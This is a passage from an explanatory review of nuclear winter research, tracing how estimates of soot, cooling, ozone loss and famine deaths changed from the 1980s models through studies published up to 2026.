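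Teller also objected that climate models used a constant average sun instead of day and night. Robert Cess of the State University of New York tested this. For one thickness of smoke, 41 watts per square metre reached the ground under the constant sun and 55 under a realistic daily cycle. The models were therefore too dark, as Teller had argued. But the NCAR model also left out the light that soot scatters, which brightened the result and cancelled about half of the error.

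Cresson Kearny made the critics' best case on the amount of smoke. He wrote to *Science* that TTAPS had overestimated smoke from wildfires by a factor of ten, but the group recalculated and found only a small decrease. He also argued that blast would bury a city's fuel under rubble. This argument was weaker, because the rubble of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had burned.

Russell Seitz later challenged the estimate of the final temperature. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986), he declared that the theory had been "laid to rest". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on his blog VVattsUpWithThat, contrasts the original figure of about −25°C with a later single-digit fall in temperature. The estimates did shrink, but −25°C was the temperature that the land might reach at the cold end of the range, not the size of the fall. A fair comparison would also need to use the same war, season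 and region.

### Adding oceans and winds

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgi Stenchikov in Moscow made the first three-dimensional calculations of nuclear winter in 1983. They used a general circulation model, which divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Their version was crude because Aleksandrov's computer had less memory than an IBM personal computer. In the model, continents cooled by 20 to 40°C, reached their lowest temperature after 10 to 20 days and took three to five months to recover halfway. American scientists criticised its coarse grid and its treatment of radiation, though Turco wrote that the calculations "deserved special recognition". Aleksandrov disappeared in March 1985 while attending a meeting in Spain, and Stenchikov continued the work.

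Sagan had cited calculations like these as confirmation of the TTAPS result. Muench and colleagues explain that they confirmed less than they appeared to, because the groups used identical or similar estimates of soot and of how well it absorbs light, and all of them skipped the first days, when separate plumes rise and spread. The smoke in their models was also so thick that hardly any sunlight got through. At a seminar where Aleksandrov spoke, the meteorologist Richard Lindzen pointed out that an optical depth of 3 or 30 would give the same temperature drop. The agreement between the models was therefore good evidence of what near-total darkness would do, but it didn't show that a war would cause such darkness.

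Covey, Schneider and Thompson did a cleaner test at NCAR in 1984. They fixed a band of smoke between 30 and 60°N, from 1 to 11 kilometres up, with an absorption optical depth of 3, and ran their model separately for July, April and January. After 10 to 15 days, land in the band was 25°C colder than normal in July, 18°C colder in April and 4°C colder in January. In the July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30°N fell below freezing within ten days, but Western Europe and the western United States cooled much less.

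Those regions lie downwind of an ocean, which cools slowly. If the sea lost 250 watts of sunlight per square metre for 30 days, and all of the missing heat came from the top 50 metres of water, each square metre would lose about 650 megajoules. Cooling that much water by one degree takes about 210 megajoules, so the sea would cool by only about 3°C. The surface of dry land cools within days because heat moves too slowly through soil to replace what is lost. The temperature difference between land and sea keeps winds blowing, and the NCAR team found that mild ocean air flowed well inland above the surface and then mixed downward.

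The season matters because smoke cools the land by blocking sunlight. In January the northern continents get little sun and depend heavily on warmth that winds bring from elsewhere, so smoke would cool them less than in July, when they depend on the sun. The column model used average sunlight for the year, so it could not show this difference.

Comparing different models with similar smoke helps separate the effect of the oceans from that of differences in smoke thickness. Cess and colleagues ran an Oregon State University model with smoke at an absorption optical depth of 1.5, a little below the TTAPS baseline. In July, land between 30 and 60°N cooled by 17°C, compared with about 30°C in the column model.

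Michael MacCracken and John Walton at Livermore tested another simplification, the assumption that the smoke was evenly spread from the start. In their model, they released 150 Tg at five points in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union and let the winds carry it. In July, places under the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35°C while large areas hardly changed. After about a month the smoke had spread almost as evenly as if it had started that way. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and only by a few degrees. The model had two layers for the whole troposphere, so it was of little use for estimating how high the smoke would rise.

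### Smoke that lifts itself

Thompson next let the smoke move up and down as well as sideways. He put 180 Tg of it over NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, at heights up to 7 kilometres. In the July run, sunlight heated the smoke and drove some of it above 20 kilometres, and smoke spread across the equator as far as 30°S. The model had no rain to remove the smoke, so its cooling was somewhat too strong.

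Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos modified the NCAR model to remove soot wherever it produced precipitation, and increased its layers from 9 to 20. For comparison, they simulated a passive tracer, particles that moved with the air but did not absorb sunlight. After about three weeks, ten times as much soot as tracer was still in the air in the July simulation, compared with three times as much in the January one.

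The difference came from self-lofting. In the July run, the air near 15 kilometres over the Arctic became about 100°C hotter than normal. With hot air above and cold ground below, the stable region that normally begins at the base of the stratosphere started 5 to 7 kilometres lower. Most of the remaining soot was then above the clouds, in air too dry to make rain. About 40 percent of the soot had washed out in the first six days, but the rest left at only about half a percent a day.

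The process was weaker with less smoke and less sunlight. Muench and colleagues reproduce the group's results after 40 days. The residence time is how long the remaining soot would take to fall to 37 percent of its current amount if the removal rate stayed the same.

| Month | Smoke released | Share left after 40 days | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 5 Tg | 7% | 17 days |
| July | 20 Tg | 22% | 40 days |
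| July | 60 Tg | 35% | 105 days |
| July | 170 Tg | 36% | 180 days |
| July | 500 Tg | 28% | 217 days |
| January | 170 Tg | 14% | 45 days |

The Los Alamos model also gave slightly less cooling than Thompson's in most cases, mainly because rain removed some of the smoke. Muench and colleagues read the figures below from the two groups' charts. They are for land in July over roughly the first two weeks.

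| Smoke | NCAR, 30–60°N | Los Alamos, 30–60°N | NCAR, 0–30°N | Los Alamos, 0–30°N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Tg | 14°C | 10°C | 4°C | 3°C |
| 170–180 Tg | 23°C | 20°C | 12°C | 8°C |
| 500–540 Tg | 26°C | 30°C | 19°C | 16°C |

Tripling the smoke from 180 to 540 Tg added only 3°C of cooling in the mid-latitudes of the NCAR model, because the sky there was already nearly dark. The extra smoke had a larger effect in the tropics. The groups worked closely together and shared much of the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate models would be. But physicists at a weapons laboratory took the newcomers' idea seriously enough to improve on it, and they found a reason for the smoke to last longer.

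### How much rains out at the start?

Global models cannot resolve a single fire, so William Cotton of Colorado State University used a thunderstorm model to simulate a burning city with a radius of 4 kilometres, under the atmospheric conditions of a June day in Denver. The plume carried 44 percent of its soot above the troposphere, and rain removed a few percent at most. Robert Banta, one of the Air Force reviewers, ran the same model in other conditions and usually found that rain removed less than 5 percent of the soot. He also found that Cotton's plume was unusually tall, and that it would stop several kilometres lower in the drier air of autumn and winter.

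Brian Golding and colleagues at the British Meteorological Office studied the next stage, when a plume is about a hundred kilometres across. In their 12-hour simulation, the sun heated the smoke, the air rose, and clouds formed that would not otherwise have existed. Such clouds might remove much of the smoke, but the model did not include any effect of the water on it. In *Nature*, the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel welcomed the study as a step from "political advocacy to a scientific exercise" and complained that other researchers had failed to quantify their uncertainties. The reviewers thought his criticism would have been fairer two years earlier.

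Measurements were slow to come. In 1985 Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington failed to get money to fly instruments through forest-fire smoke. That August, Turco watched a planned burn at Chapleau, Ontario. The smoke rose about 6 kilometres and formed a cloud without visible rain, but no aircraft was there to sample it. In late 1986, according to Science Musings (1986), American government researchers burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew several aircraft through the smoke.

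Measurements during natural fires also gave some support to the modeled link between smoke and cold. Turco and colleagues report that in September 1987 dense smoke covered the Klamath River valley, on the border of Oregon and California, for three weeks. Daytime temperatures fell as much as 20°C below normal, while nighttime lows hardly changed. This evidence is limited because the valley was small and forest smoke is paler than city smoke.

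### The assessments of 1985

Two large committees reviewed this research. The National Research Council's committee, 18 scientists led by George Carrier of Harvard, called severe climatic effects a clear possibility. Most of the models that simulated the movement of smoke came too late for its review. Its baseline assumed 180 Tg of smoke, not far below the TTAPS figure, but only about a quarter as much dust as TTAPS.

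The International Council of Scientific Unions ran the other study through its Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE). About 350 scientists took part in the project, called ENUWAR (Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War). Its second volume shifted the argument to how much cooling crops could tolerate. Muench and colleagues summarize the finding that a couple of summer months only 2 to 4°C colder than normal, combined with less sun and rain and ruined transport, could mean starvation for perhaps a billion people. If so, whether the land would cool by 15 or 30°C mattered less for the number of deaths than it had seemed to.

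The reviewers also warned that these committees were not independent of one another, because they had consulted many of the same experts. The committees' reports are more useful as a record of what specialists believed in 1985 than as a new test of those beliefs.

### Nuclear autumn

In 1986 Thompson and Schneider published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had set out his strategy. They had added rain, clumping particles, scattering, infrared effects and dust to the NCAR model. Infrared effects alone warmed the surface by about 6°C. Thompson had earlier calculated a July cooling of 23°C for 180 Tg of smoke, which this warming would reduce to about 17°C. Rain and clumping reduced the cooling further. The letters that followed discussed a cooling of only 3.5°C in the subtropics, between 10 and 30°N.

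According to the American Institute of Physics history, they expected a ruinous "nuclear fall" rather than an apocalyptic winter. Which word better describes the temperature depends on the amount of smoke. Turco and colleagues later took 25°C as the normal summer temperature of the land under the smoke. They gave a cooling of 13°C for the middle case in the latest models, which would leave 12°C, an ordinary autumn day in much of the north. They gave a cooling of 22°C for heavy smoke, which would leave 3°C, closer to winter.

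George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel of MIT replied that even "nuclear fall" might be too strong a term, since 60 Tg of smoke was perhaps the most reasonable assumption. They thought the focus on climate diverted attention from the other effects of war. According to the blog Watts Up With That, Rathjens called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" in his memory.

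Thompson and Schneider answered that a cooling of 3.5°C might still be serious, because the model was uncertain and a disturbed monsoon could cause mass starvation. They also accepted that early frosts might matter after the 30 days they had simulated. They were willing to keep the name "nuclear winter" if it covered darkness, fallout and pollution as well as cold. But they firmly disagreed with Sagan that there was a definite threshold between minor and major effects, because the cooling varied so much from place to place and with the choice of targets. This weakened his argument for a particular ceiling on warheads, but food supplies could still be in danger.

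Sagan objected that their graph showed the TTAPS curve without its allowance for the ocean. They replied that the gap would still be large if the allowance were included. Turco did not dispute the new results and wrote that summer cooling of only 5 to 10°C would severely damage farming.

### The TTAPS group revises its estimate

The 1990 TTAPS review redid the calculation using inventories of what cities contain. Individual steps in the calculation changed substantially. The 1983 totals in this table are calculated from the areas and fuel loadings of the baseline war.

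| | 1983 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation burned | 2,500 Tg | 125 Tg |
| City materials and oil burned | 4,620 Tg | 4,950 Tg |
| Soot as a share of fuel burned | About 0.5% | About 2% |
| Share of city smoke or soot removed by early rain | 25–50% | 10–25% |
| Soot produced | Roughly 20–45 Tg | 105 Tg (range 20–290) |

The new estimate included only a twentieth as much burning vegetation as before, so Kearny had been right about wildfires. The estimated total of soot still rose, because over 60 percent of it now came from burning oil, plastics and asphalt, which give off much more soot per tonne than wood. The new estimate also used a higher soot yield for wood, 1 percent. Small, well-ventilated wood fires yield up to 0.4 percent, but larger test fires with a restricted air supply yielded as much as 3 percent. Using 0.4 percent for wood would lower the total from 105 to about 81 Tg.

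The lower figure for rain came from laboratory work showing that fresh soot repels water. Only about 1 percent of soot particles from kerosene could seed a cloud droplet, compared with 25 to 75 percent of particles from wood smoke. But clean soot may pick up other material as it ages, and crude oil may behave differently from kerosene.

The formula for optical depth gives the result. If early rain takes 20 percent of 105 Tg and each gram of soot absorbs light over 7 square metres, then over the Northern Hemisphere

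$$\tau = \frac{0.8 \times 105 \times 10^{12} \times 7}{2.55 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.3$$

The authors estimated that the early studies had used about 1.4. So in 1990 they predicted darker skies than they had in 1983, but a summer cooling that averaged 10 to 20°C and reached 35°C in some places. For a war in spring, the cooling was nearly as large and frosts were more likely, because the land starts colder. The latest models also showed July rainfall over northern mid-latitude land falling by about 75 percent, and in most of them the Asian summer monsoon failed.

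The authors wrote that their many adjustments had largely offset one another, leaving "relatively minor changes" in the predicted effects. That is fair for continental interiors in summer, but it understates the change from the 1983 abstract, which gave land temperatures without accounting for oceans or season. The offsetting also calls for caution, because the new total depends on soot yields that nobody had measured in a burning city. Scouras and colleagues attribute the doubt about the more extreme predictions partly to differences in assumptions like these.

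### The oil fires in Kuwait

In 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil fields, and the very dark smoke provided an unplanned test. Sagan warned that it might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia, but in his book *The Demon-Haunted World* he later listed this among his mistakes. MEES's *Environmental Damage of Kuwaiti Oil Fires Deemed 'Insignificant'* (1992) mentions many predictions by others of harm to the entire planet.

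In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, Hobbs and Radke reported on flights through the smoke in the spring of 1991, when the fires were consuming about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. Hobbs had once failed to get money for flights over forest fires, which were much smaller. The global damage from the Kuwait fires proved insignificant. Herring, in *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke*, explains that the smoke generally stayed in the lowest 6 kilometres, where precipitation soon removed it. It stayed that low even though it was an efficient absorber of sunlight, absorbing about 40 percent of the light it intercepted.

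The forecast of distant harm depended on the soot rising into the stratosphere, which it didn't. The quantities help to explain why height was decisive. The 4.6 million barrels burned each day weighed about 630,000 tonnes. If 6 percent became soot, the 1990 review's figure for petroleum, the fires produced some 38,000 tonnes of soot a day. If rain removed it after a week, less than 0.3 Tg would be in the air at any time. But if all of it had reached the stratosphere and stayed there, six months of burning would have put nearly 7 Tg there, more than climate modellers now often assume for a war between India and Pakistan.

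This contradicted the prediction that dark smoke would reliably lift itself into the stratosphere, but it is weaker evidence about burning cities. The oil burned at hundreds of separate wells over many months, whereas a firestorm releases its heat within hours over one large area and can push smoke much higher at the start. At the Kuwaiti rate, the 400 Tg of stored oil that TTAPS expected a major war to burn would take about 21 months to burn. In the Los Alamos runs, self-lofting had also weakened as the amount of smoke fell, and 93 percent of a 5 Tg release was gone within 40 days. The Kuwait fires are therefore a good reason to doubt that small amounts of soot released low in the air will last, but a much weaker reason to doubt that 100 Tg released over burning cities in July would.

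## What have newer climate models found since 2007?

By 1990 researchers broadly agreed that a thick layer of soot would cool the land within days. But most of their three-dimensional models had followed the soot for only a few weeks, so researchers could say little about the years after a war. In 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon and colleagues published simulations that covered a decade. In these simulations, the soot stayed in the stratosphere for years, and a war with only 100 Hiroshima-size bombs cooled the whole world. Groups using other models have since confirmed most of the cooling, but they disagree about how long it would last, and nearly all started from an assumed amount of soot.

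### Longer runs, a moving ocean and a higher ceiling

Robock worked with Luke Oman and with Georgi Stenchikov, who had taken part in the first Soviet calculations. They used a model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies that combined a 13-layer ocean with a 23-layer atmosphere reaching up to 80 kilometres.

The ocean has a larger effect in long simulations than in short ones. In the 30-day simulations of the 1980s, it kept the land milder. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that the upper ocean responds to lost sunlight over roughly a decade. After several dark years, the ocean warms the continents less and keeps the land cool even as the soot thins. Snow and sea ice also spread, reflecting sunlight that darker ground and water would have absorbed.

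The model must also extend high into the atmosphere, because soot keeps rising after it enters the stratosphere. In 2008 Michael Mills and colleagues calculated that pure soot could rise to the upper stratosphere, where very little removes it, and heat the air there by about 80°C. Half of the soot was still aloft after about six years when they started with 5 Tg, and after about three years with 1 Tg. The Los Alamos group had found the same self-lofting in the 1980s, but Mills's team simulated it for much longer.

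The Australian bushfires of 2019–20 let researchers check whether self-lofting occurs. The fires put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, and satellites saw isolated bubbles of it rise as high as 35 kilometres, which confirmed that it does. But the National Academies report that most of the smoke stayed below about 22 kilometres and warmed the air by less than 4°C, which implies that only about 2.5 percent of the smoke was soot. The bushfires are therefore weak evidence for how far smoke from a burning city would rise, because that depends on how dark the smoke would be.

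### A war between India and Pakistan

In the scenario Toon and colleagues introduced in 2007, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over the other's cities. The bombs total 1.5 megatons, or 0.03 percent of the yield in the TTAPS baseline. Their number, 100, is also well below the bottom of Sagan's threshold range. Modellers usually assume the fires put 5 Tg of soot into the upper air, about 50,000 tonnes per bomb.

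Robock's group found that this would cool the world by about 1.25°C on average, more than the Tambora eruption did, and that about 0.5°C of cooling would remain after ten years. Mills and colleagues repeated the scenario in 2014 with a model that also calculated atmospheric chemistry and sea ice. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, they reported a residence time (or e-folding time) of 8.7 years for the soot, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies.

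The cold arrives more slowly than in the 1980s scenarios. The National Academies describe cooling that begins one to three months after the war, mostly between the equator and 40°N. It spreads to all the northern continents after six to nine months, when South America, southern Africa and Australia also start to cool noticeably. The world as a whole is coldest two to four years after the war, and the land cools two to four times as much as the sea.

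Estimates of how long the soot lasts differ between models. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues used a different American model and found an e-folding time of only two to three years for the same 5 Tg. After five years, 8 to 19 percent of the soot would remain in their model, compared with 56 percent in the one Mills used. Farmers would face a few bad years under Wagman's estimate and more than a decade of them under Mills's. Andrea Stenke and colleagues had used a third model in 2013 and found an intermediate lifetime of about five years.

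All these lifetimes are far longer than the few weeks the Los Alamos group found for the same 5 Tg. Much of the difference probably comes from the soot's starting height. Modellers in the newer studies commonly place the soot where the air pressure is between 300 and 150 hectopascals, roughly 9 to 13.5 kilometres up, assuming that the fires have carried it there. That is near or above the top of the layer where weather occurs, so little of the soot is exposed to rain.

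### From 5 Tg to 150 Tg

In the 2007 simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, 150 Tg of soot cooled the world by 7 to 8°C on average. Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the simulation in 2019 with the newer model that Mills had used, whose 66 layers reach 140 kilometres. In the newer model, the soot cleared faster but the surface cooled more in the first few years. In both models, summer temperatures fell below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

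Thirty times as much soot does not mean thirty times as much cooling. In the newer model, averaged over the world's cropland, 5 Tg cooled the air by at most 1.5°C and 150 Tg by at most 14.8°C. As in the early models, extra soot matters less once the sky is nearly dark. The National Academies compared the second year of many simulations and fitted a curve to the loss of sunlight at the ground. Slightly rewritten, it is

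$$\Delta S \approx 124\,e^{-m/36} - 123$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, and $m$ is the soot still in the stratosphere, in teragrams. With 5 Tg aloft, the ground loses about 15 watts. With 50 Tg it loses about 92, and with 100 Tg about 115. The second 50 Tg adds only a quarter as much dimming as the first.

The curve covers only soot, but real smoke also contains organic matter, which scatters light. Wagman's group found that adding 15 Tg of organic matter to 5 Tg of soot increased the first-year loss of sunlight by about 75 percent, while another model gave an increase of about 20 percent.

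Few researchers have looked at wars between these extremes. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) used a Canadian model to simulate the release of 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed low and was gone within a year. Doubling the release raised the peak amount that reached the higher stratosphere from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg, because more soot heats the air more, and the warmed air carries the soot upward.

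They also found an initial warming that nobody had reported before. With 12 Tg of soot from a war on 1 January, the world's surface was about 0.4°C warmer than normal in the first June to August, because the heated air sent more infrared radiation down to the ground. With 24 Tg, it was about 0.1°C colder. Long-term cooling followed in both cases. The warming looks like a temporary and limited version of what S. Fred Singer had suggested in 1984. The result needs checking in other models, since this one has a coarse stratosphere and a fairly low top, and soot from a January war gets little sunlight to lift it at first.

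### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Crutzen and Birks found little harm to the ozone layer in 1982, but they calculated only the effect of nitrogen oxides from fireballs. Modellers who later put soot in the stratosphere did find ozone loss, because the soot heats the air and hot air speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone.

For the 5 Tg war, Mills's group calculated in 2014 that the world would lose 20 to 25 percent of its ozone. Charles Bardeen and colleagues got about 25 percent in 2021, with recovery after roughly 12 years. Simchan Yook and colleagues then added chlorine and bromine from burning city materials, along with new chemistry on the smoke particles, and the loss rose to about 40 percent. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of only about 12 percent, but it is a conference abstract,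 so other scientists cannot yet examine the calculation in detail. It also reports that 5 Tg over India and Pakistan destroyed about as much ozone as 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia.

All four groups expect serious damage, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of three for the same mass of soot. The Australian fires provide some evidence from outside the models. They destroyed about 3 to 5 percent of the ozone over southern mid-latitudes, partly through reactions on organic particles that most nuclear studies had left out. The National Academies scaled this up and considered a mid-latitude loss of 10 to 25 percent plausible for 5 Tg of smoke, with a larger loss if the smoke is rich in soot.

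After a larger war, the soot would at first protect people from ultraviolet light. Bardeen's group calculated that 150 Tg of soot would eventually destroy about 75 percent of the world's ozone. Ultraviolet-B, the band that causes most sunburn, would fall by about 90 percent within six months. It would then climb to about 40 percent above normal after eight or nine years, once the soot had thinned. The ultraviolet index would exceed 35 in the tropics; the World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

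Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used these simulations to estimate deaths from skin cancer. They calculated the percentage change in cancer by multiplying the percentage change in ultraviolet dose by a factor from medical studies, and adjusted for age and skin colour. They estimated about 5,300 additional deaths in 15 years with Bardeen's 5 Tg results, and about 9,800 with Yook's. Over a century, the totals rose to about 21,000 and 75,000, because a few years of strong exposure raise a person's risk for life.

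The preprint's key points include "massive amounts of extra skin cancer deaths," which is too strong. Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000, so even the higher estimate would add only about one percent to deaths from it over a century. For the 150 Tg war, Xu and colleagues found up to 17,000 fewer deaths because of the early darkness. But that estimate assumes that the whole population of 2000 survives and spends as much time outdoors as before, while other calculations project that most people would starve in such a war. Xu and colleagues did not estimate ultraviolet damage to crops and marine life, which may matter much more.

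### From cooling to calories

The largest numbers in the debate come from a 2022 study of food by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) still relies on it.

The researchers fed the simulated temperature, rain and sunlight into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They applied the average loss in these four crops to every other crop. They used a fishery model to calculate the catch from sea temperature and plankton growth, and reduced livestock in line with pasture and feed. With 5 Tg of soot, the calories from the main crops fell by 7 percent over the first five years. With 47 Tg they fell by up to 50 percent, and with 150 Tg by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Fish could not make up the difference, since the wild marine catch supplies only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories.

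Next they had to decide what people would do. They assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat their stored food in the first year, and that each country then has only what it can produce. In the version that they quote most often, people eat half of the grain that would have gone to animals. To count the dead, they gave as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and gave everyone else nothing. If a country has $C$ kilocalories a day in total, it can feed

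$$N = \frac{C}{1911}$$

people. A country of 100 million with 1,000 kilocalories per person would feed 52 million, and the other 48 million would count as starving by the end of the second year.

| Soot | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | Change in world food calories, year 2 | People without food, end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | +13.5% | 255 million |
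| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | −5.7% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | −17.4% | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | −28.1% | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | −36.7% | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | −77.1% | 5.34 billion |

In the 5 Tg case, shown in the first row, the food available to people rises because they eat grain meant for animals, but 255 million still starve because trade ends. By the study's calculation, stopping trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5 percent of the world, or some 350 million people, without enough food. The deaths in the 5 Tg case therefore result more from countries' dependence on imports than from the cold. If people shared the food evenly around the world, everyone would have enough in that case, even with animals still eating their usual share of the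 harvest.

Trade and sharing matter less as the soot increases. With 47 Tg of soot there would still be enough food for everyone, but only if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food fairly worldwide. With 150 Tg there would not be enough, because the 2010 supply of 2,855 kilocalories per person per day would fall by 77 percent to about 650, well below what a body needs at rest. Of the famine estimates, the one for the largest war is therefore the least sensitive to assumptions about politics, but it depends the most on whether that much soot would reach the stratosphere.

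The study's often-cited estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people comes from its 37 and 47 Tg cases, in which the two countries hit cities with 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons. Both cases require larger bombs than the two countries have tested (12 to 45 kilotons) and many more of them than the original scenario.

The researchers' simplifications could make the food shortage look either worse or milder than it would be. They may have overstated it by not letting farmers switch to hardier crops, move their fields or build greenhouses, and by leaving out foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein grown from bacteria. They also counted the war dead among the people who needed food. They may have understated the shortage by assuming that fuel, fertiliser, transport and labour would remain available, since a country whose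 ports and refineries had burned would struggle to grow even what the climate allowed. The crop model also leaves out killing frosts and ultraviolet damage.

Robock and colleagues now estimate that the largest war would kill about six billion people, assuming no household food waste. The 2022 study estimated 5.1 billion deaths under the same assumption, out of a population of 6.7 billion. The same share of today's eight billion people would be about six billion, so the increase probably reflects population growth rather than more severe climate effects.

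Researchers of global catastrophic risk have mostly studied the assumptions about trade and adaptation, which can change the estimates for smaller wars the most. In 2025, Florian Jehn and colleagues examined how food trade might break down after a catastrophe. Robock and colleagues cite this work for the view that trade could be badly disrupted if the main exporters lost their harvests. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that trade would continue as normal, though assuming a complete halt is pessimistic.

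### Could it cause human extinction?

The famine study gives a better basis for this question than the list of hazards that Ehrlich and his co-authors drew up in 1983, because it shows where food would remain. Even with 150 Tg of soot, about 1.4 billion people would have enough to eat in the second year. Australia fares best because wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops, and in the model, spring wheat there grows slightly better or only slightly worse in the cold. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. This supports Brian Martin's argument about Tasmania, although refugees might arrive in large numbers, and harvests would be worse in the third and fourth years than in the second.

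Specialists who have estimated the probability of human extinction have generally put it low. In 2012 Oman, Robock's co-author on the 2007 simulations, estimated the chance that the 150 Tg case would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century, including a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, at about 1 in 1,000. His figure accounts for the chance that no such war happens. Both numbers are personal judgements, because no climate or crop model can calculate whether small, isolated groups would survive for ten or twenty years.

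Even Oman's lower estimate of the chance of extinction is ten times the one-in-a-million chance in Sagan's argument, so anyone who accepts Sagan's arithmetic about future generations still has reason to worry. But extinction remains unlikely, and the most likely outcome is a famine that kills billions and leaves many survivors in the Southern Hemisphere.

### The soot as an assumption

*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Clean Air*, simulates the most recent regional scenario, a war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. According to the University of Exeter's announcement (*Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*), the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia by about 5°C and the United States by about 4°C. Rainfall over mid-latitude cropland fell by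 about 40 percent, and the disruption lasted some six years. Mayne, who models other planets, called the work a good example of what planetary science can contribute to understanding the Earth.

The model was British, so its result is a useful check on the American ones. But the researchers started the simulation with 5 Tg of soot already in the stratosphere. They justify this amount in a supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*. About 30 million people live in the region, with 7 to 15 tonnes of burnable material each, a figure from Toon's 2007 work. If 70 percent of this material is in towns, 4 percent of what burns becomes soot and a fifth of the soot is lost near the fires, then burning all the towns would put 4.7 to 10 Tg into the air. The researchers assumed that the explosions would ignite 30 to 70 percent of the fuel in towns, which gives 1.4 to 7.1 Tg. They acknowledge that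 the uncertainties are large.

Their fallout calculation assumes a rather different war. It spaces 100 ground-level explosions evenly over more than 600,000 square kilometres with an average of 49 people per square kilometre. These bombs would mostly miss the towns and seem unlikely to burn a third or more of the urban fuel. The local danger from fallout would be severe. Without shelter, nearly a million people would receive at least one sievert in two days, enough to cause radiation sickness.

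The global part of the fallout is much smaller than the announcement suggests. About 40 percent of the long-lived radioactive material falls in the Southern Hemisphere, but the study's maps show at most about 10 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre after ten years. By the study's conversion factor, that is an external dose of 0.13 millisieverts over 50 years, less than most people receive from natural sources in a month. The calculation is still useful because the National Academies did not cover fallout in their 2025 review.

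Most of the other studies also begin with an assumed mass of soot at an assumed height. The Earth cools after such a release in British, Canadian, Swiss and American models, and this agreement supports the physics of the response. However, none of these runs tests whether the fires would put the soot in the stratosphere. The models are also not fully independent, since several of the groups share authors or use versions of the same American model.

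Two studies of the same hypothetical war between India and Pakistan provide the clearest evidence that the dispute is now about the soot. Mills and colleagues concluded in 2014 that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs would cause a global nuclear winter, and Jon Reisner and colleagues concluded in 2018 that they would not. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how much fuel each group thought would burn, and to how much soot they put into their climate models and where. Both groups used the same atmospheric model, and both found that soot reaching the stratosphere had a lifetime of about eight years.

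## How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos tested how much assumptions about soot affected the simulated climate. Releasing 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres up produced about as much cooling as earlier studies had found, but there was no nuclear winter when they used the soot from their own simulation of a burning city. The two cases differed in the amount of soot and, above all, in how high it rose.

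### Five numbers multiplied together

In 1980 Wolfgang Seiler and Paul Crutzen, who later drew attention to the smoke from nuclear war, published a formula for the emissions from burning vegetation. The National Academies apply it to cities. With one more term for the soot's height, it becomes

$$M = A \times F \times C \times Y \times L$$

where $M$ is the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, $A$ the area burned, $F$ the fuel loading, $C$ the share of the fuel that burns, $Y$ the soot yield (the mass of soot from each unit of burned fuel) and $L$ the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere, either in the fire's own plume or later through self-lofting. An estimate that is twice too high for each of the five terms makes the result 32 times too high.

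The usual figure for a war between India and Pakistan is 5 Tg from 100 fires. If each fire covers 13 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of the Hiroshima firestorm, then

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{g}}{100 \times 13 \times 10^{6}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 3{,}800\ \text{g per m}^2$$

Every square metre has to produce about 3.8 kilograms of soot. In 2019 Toon's group used a yield of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. At that yield, a city needs about 190 kilograms of fuel per square metre, even if all the fuel burns and all the soot reaches the stratosphere. If early rain removes a fifth of the soot, as the TTAPS group assumed in 1990, the city needs about 240 kilograms per square metre.

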